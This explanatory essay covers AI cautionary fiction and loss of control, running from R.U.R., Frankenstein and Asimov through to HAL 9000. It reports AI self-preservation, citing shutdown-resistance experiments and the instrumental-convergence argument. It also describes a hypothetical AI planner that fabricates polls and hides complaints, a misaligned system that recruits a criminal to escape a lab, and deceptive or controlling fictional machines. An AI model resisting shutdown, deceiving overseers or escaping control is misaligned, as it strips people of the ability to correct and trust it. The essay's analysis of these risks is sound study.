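# Fiction as a warning about AI: how films and stories show people losing control of automated systems

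## What makes a story about AI a warning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that would take intelligence in a person. Writers imagined its failures long before engineers could build it. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, a play about manufactured workers, in 1920. Since then novels, feature films and, more recently, short films from campaign groups have shown machines that outwit, obstruct or harm the people who made them. Many writers offer such stories as warnings. The Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, quoted in Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, says speculative storytelling "has the capacity to serve as a warning". Such stories matter in practice because, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, the way people talk about a new technology can significantly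 influence its development, regulation and public standing.

A story can be frightening, though, without warning anybody of anything. The folk form that does warn is the cautionary tale, and it has four parts: a rule or limit, a breach, a harm that follows from the breach, and a lesson for the audience. Here is a complete one, invented for the purpose:

> A river town's charter requires an engineer's signature to move any gate on the dam or to keep one shut in a storm. One busy spring, the mayor lets the dam's control program skip the signatures. The program's only instruction is to keep the reservoir full, and it does so through a week of rain. The dam bursts at night, and the next mayor has the old rule carved over the control-room door.

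The signature is the rule, the mayor commits the breach, the flood is the harm and the carving is the lesson. Real examples are seldom this clear. Often the characters discover the rule only by breaking it, and the audience has to work out the lesson alone. Without a rule, though, the same flood would make this a disaster story, because it wouldn't show what the next mayor could do differently.

### Loss of control, misalignment, superintelligence

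People lose control of an automated system that affects them when they can no longer correct, stop or redirect it. By this definition, the town has not lost control of its dam for most of that wet week, because anyone who looked could have opened the gates by hand. It loses control once opening them would no longer help.

Specialists usually use "loss of control" to mean something larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same test, "no clear path to regaining control", and adds that cases range from accidental to intentional, since somebody could release a highly autonomous system on purpose. Neither definition specifies who or what is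 in control afterwards, and possibly nothing is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A story about a machine that seizes power therefore shows only one kind of loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works against the people overseeing it, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Active loss requires that the system be capable of undermining control, that it have a propensity to do so, and that people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Cautionary tales tend to place the failure in the third condition, because characters can grant or refuse access and permissions. Experts disagree widely about whether all three conditions will ever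 hold at once. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It can happen in two ways. The makers may specify the wrong goal, as when the town wanted safety and a water supply but wrote down "keep the reservoir full". Or they may specify the right goal and the system may learn a different one. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" produced the same behaviour, so nobody could have told which the agent had learned.

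Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for the think tank Sapience Project, describes it as the level at which ordinary measures such as IQ scores become meaningless. The idea is useful to storytellers because it explains why the characters can't outthink the AI. But a system doesn't need superintelligence to cause harm. The dam program, for example, could run on a very old computer.

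### Four sources of harm

The flood could have come about in other ways, and each would teach the town something different.

Some stories warn of a hostile machine that harms people because it hates them. The best-known example is Skynet, the malevolent superintelligence of *The Terminator*. Eden reports that nearly all the serious literature on superintelligence rejects this idea, on the grounds that hatred would have no reason to appear spontaneously in software and that people expect it only because they picture machines as human. Eden wrote this in 2016, before chatbots that learn from human text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one early chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", though nobody had intended it to. Chatbots can therefore produce hostile output, but a threatening sentence is poor evidence that anything like a hostile motive lies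 behind it.

In the version told above, the machine is indifferent or literal. The program bears the town no ill will and holds the water at the level someone typed in. An indifferent machine can also be intelligent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, describes a hypothetical AI planner that settles on one ideal layout for every neighbourhood in a new city. The planner fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints, believing that residents would agree with it "if they knew better". The paper distinguishes misalignment from plain mistakes, such as an AI joking about death to a user at a funeral when nobody has told it where the user is.

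In another version of the story, an extortionist gets the password to the program that controls the gates and uses it to flood the town. This is misuse, because the program works correctly and a person uses it to do harm. The lesson is then about security and access, since a better-designed program would only have been more useful to the extortionist.

The last version has no villain and no malfunction. Every town on the river sells electricity from its dam, the towns that dropped the signature sell it more cheaply, and a mayor who insists on the rule loses the customers and then the election. Harm that arises this way, from competition, dependence or concentrated power, is called structural risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues for treating it separately from misuse and accident, which both focus attention on the final step before the harm. Its historical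 example is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent but disputed account, their interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped cause the war. The paper's test is to ask whether changing one person's behaviour would reduce the danger. If the danger would stay about the same, the cause is structural, and as with an avalanche, it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

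A structural cause can easily pass for a technical one. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A film about the crash that centred on a malfunctioning robot would miss the pressures that led engineers to disable the brake.

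Real cases often mix the four. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what bears the main responsibility, cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit a single category. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the laboratory. The labels are still useful, because an audience that learns from a story to blame the wrong source will look for the wrong remedy. Walton makes a similar complaint about the uprising plot, which he thinks is a bad fit for harms such as surveillance and widening inequality because they have no humanlike culprit.

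### Why an indifferent machine might resist the off switch

Machines in fiction fight to stay switched on. Arguably, they might do this without fearing death, although it is natural to assume the author has given them that fear.

Suppose the dam program picks whichever course gives the best chance of a full reservoir at the end of the month. With the program running, that chance is 95%. With the program off and a part-time engineer at the gates, it is 60%. Now the engineer reaches for the switch. Nothing in the program places any value on its own existence, but accepting the switch scores 60 and preventing it scores 95, less whatever the prevention costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the comparison as an inequality, which in simplified notation is

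$$V(\text{continue} \mid h) > V(\text{stop} \mid h)$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $V$ is how well a course of action does by the system's own standard. Replace the full reservoir with almost any other goal, from winning at chess to curing a disease, and the inequality tends to come out the same way. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains the reasoning, which goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom after him, a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. Bostrom's name for the general pattern is instrumental convergence: very different ends call for some of the same means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a shorter version, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

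The argument that a system will resist being turned off has gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that staying on is sometimes useless, because the job is done or another system will take over, and that a system's standard may favour accepting an authorised interruption. A system that prefers to keep running may also have no means of resisting. For example, a dam program that controls only the gates cannot lock the engineer out.

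In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises a stronger objection, which is that "staying on would help with this goal" supports "the system will probably try to stay on" only if the system has no conflicting goals. If the system might also care about what people want, staying on could serve one goal but set back its goals as a whole. The argument needs even more support if it is meant to show a risk of catastrophe for humanity, since a catastrophe would also set back a great many goals.

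Formal versions of the argument also depend on their assumptions. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. By the same theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will press the button itself. One of the assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, so the proof no longer applies if a designer can make it care. Thorstad offers his dog as a counterexample to the general argument. The dog very much wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks.

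Thorstad reviews some experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers said that the instruction outranked every other. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how to shut down.

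These results fit the argument, since the models apparently kept going just to finish a list of sums. They fit equally well with the more mundane explanation that the models had two conflicting instructions and followed the first. Thorstad adds that this was a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one model. The argument gives storytellers a motive for a machine that doesn't require malice, but it doesn't establish how likely a machine is to act on that motive.

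### Entertainment, campaigns and forecasts

An audience should also know whether a story was made to entertain or to persuade. Most AI fiction is made to entertain. The warning may be a by-product, and the makers include whatever makes the danger dramatic, such as a face, a voice or a countdown, whether or not it is likely. When a campaign commissions fiction, it starts with a lesson, often that a law is needed, and pays someone to find a plot that conveys it. Viewers can fairly ask who paid for the story and what they are meant to do after watching it.

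A scenario written as a forecast may read like a short story, with characters and a climax, but it is a claim that real events could well go this way, usually in a stated order and by stated dates. When those dates arrive, readers can compare the forecast with what happened.

These categories overlap. *AI 2041*, the 2021 book by Chen and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, alternates Chen's short stories with Lee's essays on where the technology is heading. Google DeepMind's very short story about a city planner instead illustrates a definition. It gives no date or probability, so nobody could score it as a prediction, and quoting it as one would be a mistake.

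### The warning that defeats itself

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a warning about human conduct can affect what it predicts, because people may hear it and change what they do. Suppose the mayor had read the story of the dam and kept requiring the signatures, and the dam held. Ten years later, a councillor proposes abolishing the requirement because it costs money and the dam has never burst.

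Simple arithmetic shows the councillor's mistake. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the warning is right. If it is right, dropping the rule creates a 50% chance of a flood within ten years, and if it is wrong, there is no chance of a flood. If the town drops the rule and stays dry for ten years, the resident should lower the 50% to about 33%. But if the town keeps the rule, and the rule cuts the chance of a flood to 2% even if the warning is right, ten dry years should lower the resident's figure only to 49.5%. When people heed a warning and the precaution works, they will probably see no disaster whether or not the warning was right, so the absence of disaster cannot by itself settle the question.

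Someone who warned of a danger that never existed can also point to the ten dry years and take the credit. But waiting for a flood to find out whether the warning was right is a poor policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", because measures taken on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful, but the harm they are meant to prevent may arrive before the evidence is good.

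Evidence other than the absence of a flood can help. The control room's log may record near misses. A neighbouring town may have dropped the rule, with or without a flood afterwards. Sometimes a calculation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by exploding one, so they ruled it out by calculation.

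## Where did the cautionary plots come from?

The oldest artificial servants in literature carry no warning. In the *Iliad*, the lame god Hephaestus forges women of gold who help him move about his workshop without incident. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with these women and describes CFI's research on nearly 3,000 years of stories about intelligent machines. CFI's researchers found that many of the stories are about control. Either people can't master the tool, or it acquires a will of its own and turns on them.

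Three plots account for much of the modern tradition. In the revolt plot, machines turn against their makers out of resentment, ambition or self-preservation. In the literal-obedience plot, a machine or magical servant causes harm by doing exactly what somebody told it to do. In the dependence plot, people come to depend on a system they can't repair or overrule. The blame falls on different people in each plot, so the advice to the reader differs too.

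### Revolt

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual starting point. Victor Frankenstein, a student of science, builds a living creature out of dead matter, finds it hideous and runs away on the night it wakes. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, who drive it off when it shows itself. It asks Victor for a companion. Victor agrees but destroys the companion before finishing it, and the creature murders Victor's friend and his bride.

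Frankenstein's creature turns violent only after Victor, its maker, abandons it and everyone it approaches recoils, so a reader can blame Victor for neglect at least as much as for ambition. Victor prefers to blame ambition, and he tells his story to an Arctic explorer as a warning against the thirst for knowledge. Yet when the explorer's frightened crew ask to go home, he makes a speech urging them on. The novel supports both a rule against making such a creature and a rule against abandoning it once made. Only the second helps once the creature exists, but people who use "Frankenstein" as shorthand for forbidden science remember only the first.

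A century later, Karel Čapek moved the plot into a factory in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot". According to Seton Hill University's online guide to the play, Čapek wrote it in 1920, and it premiered in Prague in 1921 and was produced in New York in 1922. The discussion below uses Paul Selver's English version, published in 1923. The guide notes that Selver merged two of the Robot characters and considerably toned down the ending.

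Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) takes place on an island where a company manufactures workers out of artificial flesh. Old Rossum, the physiologist who discovered the living substance, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, shut the old man up in a laboratory and went into business. Harry Domin, the general manager, asks a visitor, Helena Glory, which sort of worker is best from a practical point of view. She guesses the most honest and hard-working, and he answers, "The one that is the cheapest." Young Rossum had gone through human anatomy and left out whatever didn't contribute to work, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano.

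The managers in R.U.R. are proud of their figures. A Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Busman, who runs the commercial side, says any factory that doesn't buy Robots will go under. Domin sincerely expects that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will need a job. Helena comes to liberate the Robots, but agrees to marry Domin by the end of the first act.

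Ten years later, nearly everything has gone wrong, though so far the Robots have only done what people told them to do. American workmen smashed the Robots that had replaced them, so people gave the Robots guns. Governments then bought Robots as soldiers. Women have stopped having children. The universities petition the company to restrict production before humanity dies out, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want larger armies and the manufacturers keep ordering more Robots. Helena asks Dr Gall, the company's head of physiology, whether anyone has demanded a complete stop. He replies that nobody has the courage: "People would stone him to death."

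Then a Robot organisation calls on all Robots to kill every human being, spare the factories and go back to work. On the island, the Robots spare only Alquist, the company's builder, because he works with his hands.

The managers in *R.U.R.* have plenty of warning before the Robots revolt. In the first act, we learn that a Robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a fault in the mechanism and send the Robot to the stamping mill. Helena suggests that it might be a sort of revolt, but Domin assures her that it will be remedied. He later sees enough signs of trouble to order a warship six months ahead. Yet when he wrongly believes that the revolt has failed, he plans to open a factory in every country and make Robots of different colours and languages, who will hate one another too much ever to unite.

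Čapek also gives his Robots' fear of death an ordinary origin. In the first act, a Robot typist calmly agrees to let the staff cut her open. Robots who feel no pain damage themselves, which is expensive, so Gall is working on pain nerves "for industrial reasons". By the second act, a Robot named Radius jumps at the prick of a needle and trembles when Gall describes the stamping mill. Radius also says he wants to be master over people, and he later leads the attack.

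With the Robots surrounding the house, the managers spend much of the third act arguing about who is to blame. One blames only the Robots. Alquist blames everybody in the room, including himself, for destroying mankind in the name of profit and progress. Gall first accuses Europe of teaching Robots to fight, then confesses that he secretly made a few hundred of them more irritable and more like people. Helena says he did it because she asked him to. She had hoped that if Robots were more human, they would understand people better and so couldn't hate them. "Nobody can hate man more than man," Domin tells her. Busman calculates that there is about one of Gall's Robots for every million ordinary ones, which he considers too few to matter. He blames the sheer number of Robots, and says that demand, rather than the management, always controlled it.

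Busman sold the Robots, so he has reason to favour this theory, but the plot mostly supports it. Births had stopped, and the universities had predicted extinction, before the Robots organised. If Gall had refused Helena, people might still have died out, only more slowly. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, that makes the danger structural, because a change in one person's conduct wouldn't have removed it. But a revolt may need only a few hundred ringleaders, and Radius is one of the Robots Gall altered. A reader could conclude that people shouldn't make workers who can resent them, or that they shouldn't let demand decide how many workers they make. Critics paid more attention to the revolt than to the demand for Robots. After a public discussion in London that included George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, Čapek replied that as the author he "was much more interested in men than in Robots".

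In the bleak and rather funny epilogue, the Robots have spent their first year of freedom digging a billion tons of coal and running nine million spindles day and night, and they have no room left for what they have made. "For whom?" asks Alquist. They had thought it was for future generations, but Helena burnt the only instructions for making Robots, and in twenty years no Robots will be left.

### Literal obedience

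The coal piles up because the Robots keep doing the work the company made them for after the reason for it has gone. Older tales build a whole plot on this. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a magician goes out and leaves a boy to fetch water, but the boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom do it. The broom works quickly and well, but when the tub overflows, the boy finds that he has forgotten the words that stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves become brooms that carry water. He is close to drowning when the magician comes home, speaks the words and scolds him. The broom has followed its instructions, so the fault is the boy's, and the lesson is to learn the spell that stops the broom before using the one that starts it.

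In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death. The sergeant-major tries to burn the paw, but his host rescues it and wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the family's son works then comes to tell the parents that their son has died in an accident. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear knocking in the dark, and use the third wish to send away whatever is at the door.

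The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, turned these tales into an argument about computers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always remain under their control. His counterexample was a kind of checkers (draughts) program that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer.

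A machine that learns may find strategies its makers never foresaw. It also works faster than they do, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has done it. An off switch may then be of little use, because nobody knows in time that they need to use it. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't sense where his limbs are, so he can't stand any better than if he were paralysed. If people can't usefully step in partway, the outcome depends on the instruction they gave at the start. Wiener writes that they had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose ...".

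The magic in the tales goes wrong in the same way. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), says that it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father in "The Monkey's Paw" asked for £200 without adding that he wanted his son to stay alive.

For an industrial case, Wiener imagines a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, under a heap of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Some invented figures show how. Suppose the factory can make up to 100,000 bottles a day at 10p each, and shops will take 60,000 a day at 15p each. If the factory makes $q$ bottles in a day, the owner's profit in pounds is

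$$\text{profit}(q) = 0.15 \times \min(q,\ 60{,}000) - 0.10 \times q$$

The owner cares about profit, but his instruction covers only $q$. Profit rises with $q$ up to 60,000 bottles a day, when he makes £3,000. Each bottle after that costs him 10p and earns nothing, but still counts towards the target. So the machine makes 100,000 a day, and he loses £1,000 a day. After six months the machine has met its target every day, but the owner is about £180,000 poorer and has 7.2 million bottles in the yard.

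A trial run might not have caught this. In a smaller factory with a limit of 50,000 bottles a day, "make as many bottles as possible" and "make as much money as possible" would have led to the same behaviour, much as "get the coin" and "go to that spot" did for the game-playing agent. The wording is also hard to fix, because each new version leaves out something the owner thought too obvious to mention. An instruction to maximise sales would let the machine sell bottles for a penny. An instruction to maximise this year's profit would let it thin the glass until the bottles broke in customers' hands the year after.

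Wiener worried that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which he thought quite likely. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game left out the country's survival, a machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

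Not all of Wiener's tales fit his argument. The broom is a fair likeness of a simple machine, but the paw's wishes are supposed to end badly, because the holy man who enchanted it wanted to prove the folly of defying fate. A machine that was merely literal would have no bias toward cruel outcomes, and most ways of getting £200 don't involve a son's death. Wiener also uses the jinni from the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him, and who is simply hostile. The comparison with the paw still supports a narrower point. A literal machine gives the son's life no weight, so whether he lives depends on whether his death happens to be useful for getting the money.

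Wiener points out that a goal-seeking machine won't necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to. The bottle machine could work out what its owner meant, even predict the owner's despair perfectly, and still go on making bottles. Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant who is both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He supposed that in ancient Rome, many clever Greek slaves must have ended up managing their masters.

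As a remedy, he wanted machines to let people check their progress and turn back if they have to, since that is how people mostly get what they want. He wrote that he would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without "a handle by which I could take over control" if it headed for a tree. He thought failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were necessary but far from sufficient, because an engineer can design one only for a danger that somebody has already recognised.

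Wiener describes a type of customer, the "gadget worshiper", who wants a subordinate that never answers back, and he mentions Čapek's Robots as an example of what such people want. Some of them also want the machine to bear the responsibility for a terrible decision, which he compares to putting blank cartridges among the live ones for a firing squad. In Wiener's version of the plot, then, the person who gave the order is to blame, especially if they gave it to avoid thinking.

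Jack Williamson had already written a story in which the order given to the robots is kind. In "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge, horrified by a war that his own discoveries made possible, builds robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots forbid driving, kitchen knives and rough sports because people get hurt doing these things. If someone becomes unhappy about this, the robots regard the unhappiness as another harm and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. People end up sitting with folded hands because the robots have left them nothing to do.

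Sledge's mistake is harder to spot than the factory owner's. Most people would approve his directive on a first reading, and might not notice that it leaves no room for anyone to take a risk or refuse help. Sledge also feared that somebody would turn the robots back into weapons, so he took the sensible precaution of making the directive almost impossible to tamper with. But this protection against misuse also makes mistakes hard to correct, and when he tries to undo his work, the robots stop him too.

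### Dependence and obstruction

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in small underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, baths, music, medicine and moving pictures of their friends at the press of a button. The Machine has no ambition and hardly any instructions to misread. Vashti, who lectures on music, is content with this life, but her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants to meet her face to face. He reminds her that men made the Machine: "Great men, but men." When he later tells her that he has been up to the surface, where officially little survives, and has seen someone living there, she concludes that he is mad.

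In the years that follow, the authorities abolish respirators, which people believe they need to visit the surface. A few lecturers complain, then find that they can compile lectures on the sea from earlier ones. People begin to pray to the Machine. Kuno tells his mother in one more message that the Machine is stopping. She laughs and repeats the phrase to a friend, who can't make sense of it.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the first faults are small. A gasping noise spoils Vashti's music, so she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that personal complaints to it must go through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. After a while she hears the gasps as part of the tune. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and bath water that stinks. When beds stop appearing all over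 the world, some people suspect a saboteur and call for his death, until the committee calms everybody by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Near the end, the people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. Then communication fails, followed by the light and the air, and the people underground die in their thousands.

Forster doesn't name a culprit. His narrator says the Central Committee announced the changes but no more caused them than kings had caused the wars of the imperial age. The Committee gave way to a pressure whose source nobody knew. Each year people served the Machine more efficiently and understood it less, until no one alive understood the whole of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would call this passive loss of control.

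Forster also gives a test for when dependence has gone too far. He compares the Machine to a garment, which was good as long as people could take it off. By that test, the loss of the respirators matters more than the loss of the beds, though it happens while everything still works and hardly anyone minds. The final collapse is less convincing as a warning. It kills so many people at once because the whole world depends on a single Machine with no backup, while real infrastructure is usually made up of separate systems and tends to fail a piece at a time. People's gradual acceptance of bad bath water is more convincing because it doesn't depend on there being only one Machine.

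Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) involves even less machinery and is told entirely through letters, forms and punched cards. A book club sends Walter Child a damaged copy of Kipling's *Kim*. He returns it, and the club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* and keeps billing him. He refuses to pay. The dispute goes to a collection agency and then into court records, where the book's title becomes a charge of kidnapping Stevenson. Since Stevenson is dead, the charge becomes murder, and Child is sentenced to death. The governor grants a pardon, but it comes back to the governor because he hasn't filled in the correct form.

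These computers do not learn or have goals. Each one processes the record it receives and passes the result to the next, which accepts it without checking. Anyone who read the file could see that a novelist who died in 1894 could not have been kidnapped in 1965. Several characters do notice that something is wrong, but none can overrule the record in time. Forster's characters are helpless because they no longer understand their system, so better education might have saved them. Dickson's characters understand the mistake but lack the authority to correct it, and they needed a clerk who could cancel the faulty record.

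### Asimov's dissent

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist who became one of the best-known American science-fiction writers, was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that people build safeguards into dangerous things, such as handles on knives and banisters on stairs, and he saw no reason to think robot manufacturers would be less sensible.

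The manufacturers in Asimov's stories build the Three Laws of Robotics into their robots. He first set out the laws in full in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second makes it obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third makes it protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with the First or the Second. In principle, this ranking stops a robot from fighting to stay switched on, because obedience comes before survival. But a robot that believed people would come to harm without it would have to refuse an order to shut down, and Williamson's robots reason in roughly this way.

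Asimov knew that the Laws had gaps, and he based many of his plots on them. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. When it doesn't return, they find it running in circles around the selenium pool. One of them gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy is also an expensive model with a strengthened Third Law, which pushes it away from a danger near the pool. The pull stays constant, but the push grows as Speedy gets closer. Speedy circles at the distance where the two balance, until one of the men walks out into the deadly heat and triggers the First Law.

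Speedy breaks no law, and the mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) doesn't either, as it interprets the law. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they hope to hear. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Machines that manage the world economy quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence, reasoning that humanity would suffer without the Machines. People have lost control of their own future and barely noticed. One character finds this horrible, but Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, thinks it may be wonderful.

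Kanta Dihal, a CFI researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge article, calls the Laws a storytelling device: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Reading them as a design would therefore be a mistake, and Dihal found it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to them.

Asimov rejected the revolt plot but went on to write the literal-obedience plot with better-behaved machines. His stories differ mainly in how they tend to end, often with competent people solving a failure as a puzzle by reasoning about the Laws. That may well be a fairer picture of engineers than Čapek's. But it assumes that they will notice a failure, such as a robot going in circles, and have time to correct it, which Wiener doubted.

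### What later works inherited

HAL 9000 and Colossus, two famous film computers that defy their operators, belong to a tradition that already had conventions, including the proud maker. Victor Frankenstein wants to create life, old Rossum wants to replace God and Sledge wants to end war. A proud maker gives the audience someone to blame, which is convenient for a dramatist but can be misleading. Old Rossum is long dead when *R.U.R.* opens, and customers who want cheap cloth keep the factory running. Forster and Dickson have no maker in their stories, so they have to show responsibility divided among committees and clerks, which is harder to dramatise.

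Another convention is the ignored warning. In "The Monkey's Paw", the sergeant-major urges his host to let the paw burn. Universities petition to limit robot production in *R.U.R.*, and in "The Machine Stops" Kuno tells his mother, Vashti, that the Machine is stopping. These warnings tell the audience the rule before anyone breaks it, so the harm doesn't look like bad luck. The convention also flatters people who issue warnings, since in fiction they are nearly always right. The characters' reasons for ignoring them are more instructive. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" wants £200, and the shareholders in *R.U.R.* want their dividends. Vashti has never known the Machine to stop and can't imagine what Kuno means.

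These stories also lack a usable off switch, for different reasons. The apprentice has forgotten the word that ends the spell, Sledge has sealed his directive against everyone including himself, and Dickson's governor has the authority to stop an execution but lacks the required form. In *R.U.R.* the managers' last hope is to bargain with the secret of making Robots, but Helena, meaning well, has burned it. Authors have a practical reason to remove the switch, since a story in which somebody simply turns the machine off would end too soon. The frequency of missing switches in fiction is therefore no evidence of how often real machines lack them, but the particular ways they go missing can still help an engineer decide what to check.

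The last convention is that characters learn their lesson late. Goethe's apprentice gets a scolding and another chance, but most of his successors are less lucky. In *R.U.R.*, the managers argue about who is to blame only when the Robots have surrounded the house. In the ruins at the end of "The Machine Stops", Kuno tells his mother that there are still people on the surface, hiding until civilisation stops. She is afraid that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow. "Never," says Kuno. "Humanity has learnt its lesson." As he speaks, an airship crashes into the city and kills them both.

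## How do films show a machine outwitting people?

A machine's planning is harder to show in a film than in a short story, where the writer can state in a sentence what the machine has worked out and why. On screen, a computer looks the same whether it is planning a takeover or doing routine work. Films therefore mostly show the plan through its effects on people, and directors rely on a few techniques to do this.

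Films usually give the machine a voice or a face, so the audience has something to watch and a reason to wonder what lies behind it. In the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, the AI has no body, so the films give it a human henchman. A character may lose a conversation with the machine without noticing, by revealing something or agreeing to something small. When the machine refuses a command, the audience sees who is in charge. A late reveal can show that the machine had already prepared for the hero's plan. A race to the off switch turns the contest of wits into a physical one, which is much easier to film.

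### HAL 9000

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, uses all of these devices. Five astronauts are travelling to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation, and a computer called HAL 9000 runs the ship. On screen, HAL is a red lens and a courteous voice. Kubrick first cast Martin Balsam as the voice, thought he sounded too American, and replaced him with Douglas Rain, whose accent he called "bland mid-Atlantic".

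In a television interview quoted in Filmsite's *2001*, a scene-by-scene guide to the film, HAL describes his series of computers as "foolproof and incapable of error". He then plays chess with one of the astronauts, Frank Poole, and announces the moves that will lead to checkmate. Poole glances at the board, agrees and resigns without checking the moves. Filmsite notes that HAL gets one of them wrong, saying "Bishop Three" instead of "Bishop Six", which may be a clue or just a slip in the script.

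HAL next asks the mission commander, Dave Bowman, whether he has had second thoughts about the mission, and mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon. The rumours are true. HAL knows, but Bowman doesn't, that the ship is following a signal from an alien object, a black monolith. HAL may be finding out how much Bowman suspects. Bowman asks if HAL is working up his crew psychology report, and HAL says "Of course I am," using the excuse Bowman has given him.

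Moments later, HAL reports that a part in the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes outside to fetch the part but finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Then Mission Control reports that an identical computer on Earth, working from the same data, indicates that HAL is mistaken. HAL blames human error. The film never makes clear whether his false alarm is a mistake or a ploy to get an astronaut outside the ship.

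Poole and Bowman shut themselves in a small pod to talk in private. They order HAL to rotate it, and when the pod doesn't move, they conclude that he can't hear them. Poole says he has a bad feeling about HAL. Bowman replies that putting the part back was HAL's own idea, and that it would be the surest way to prove him wrong. "It would be if he knew he was wrong," says Poole. They agree that if the part doesn't fail, they will have to disconnect HAL's higher functions.

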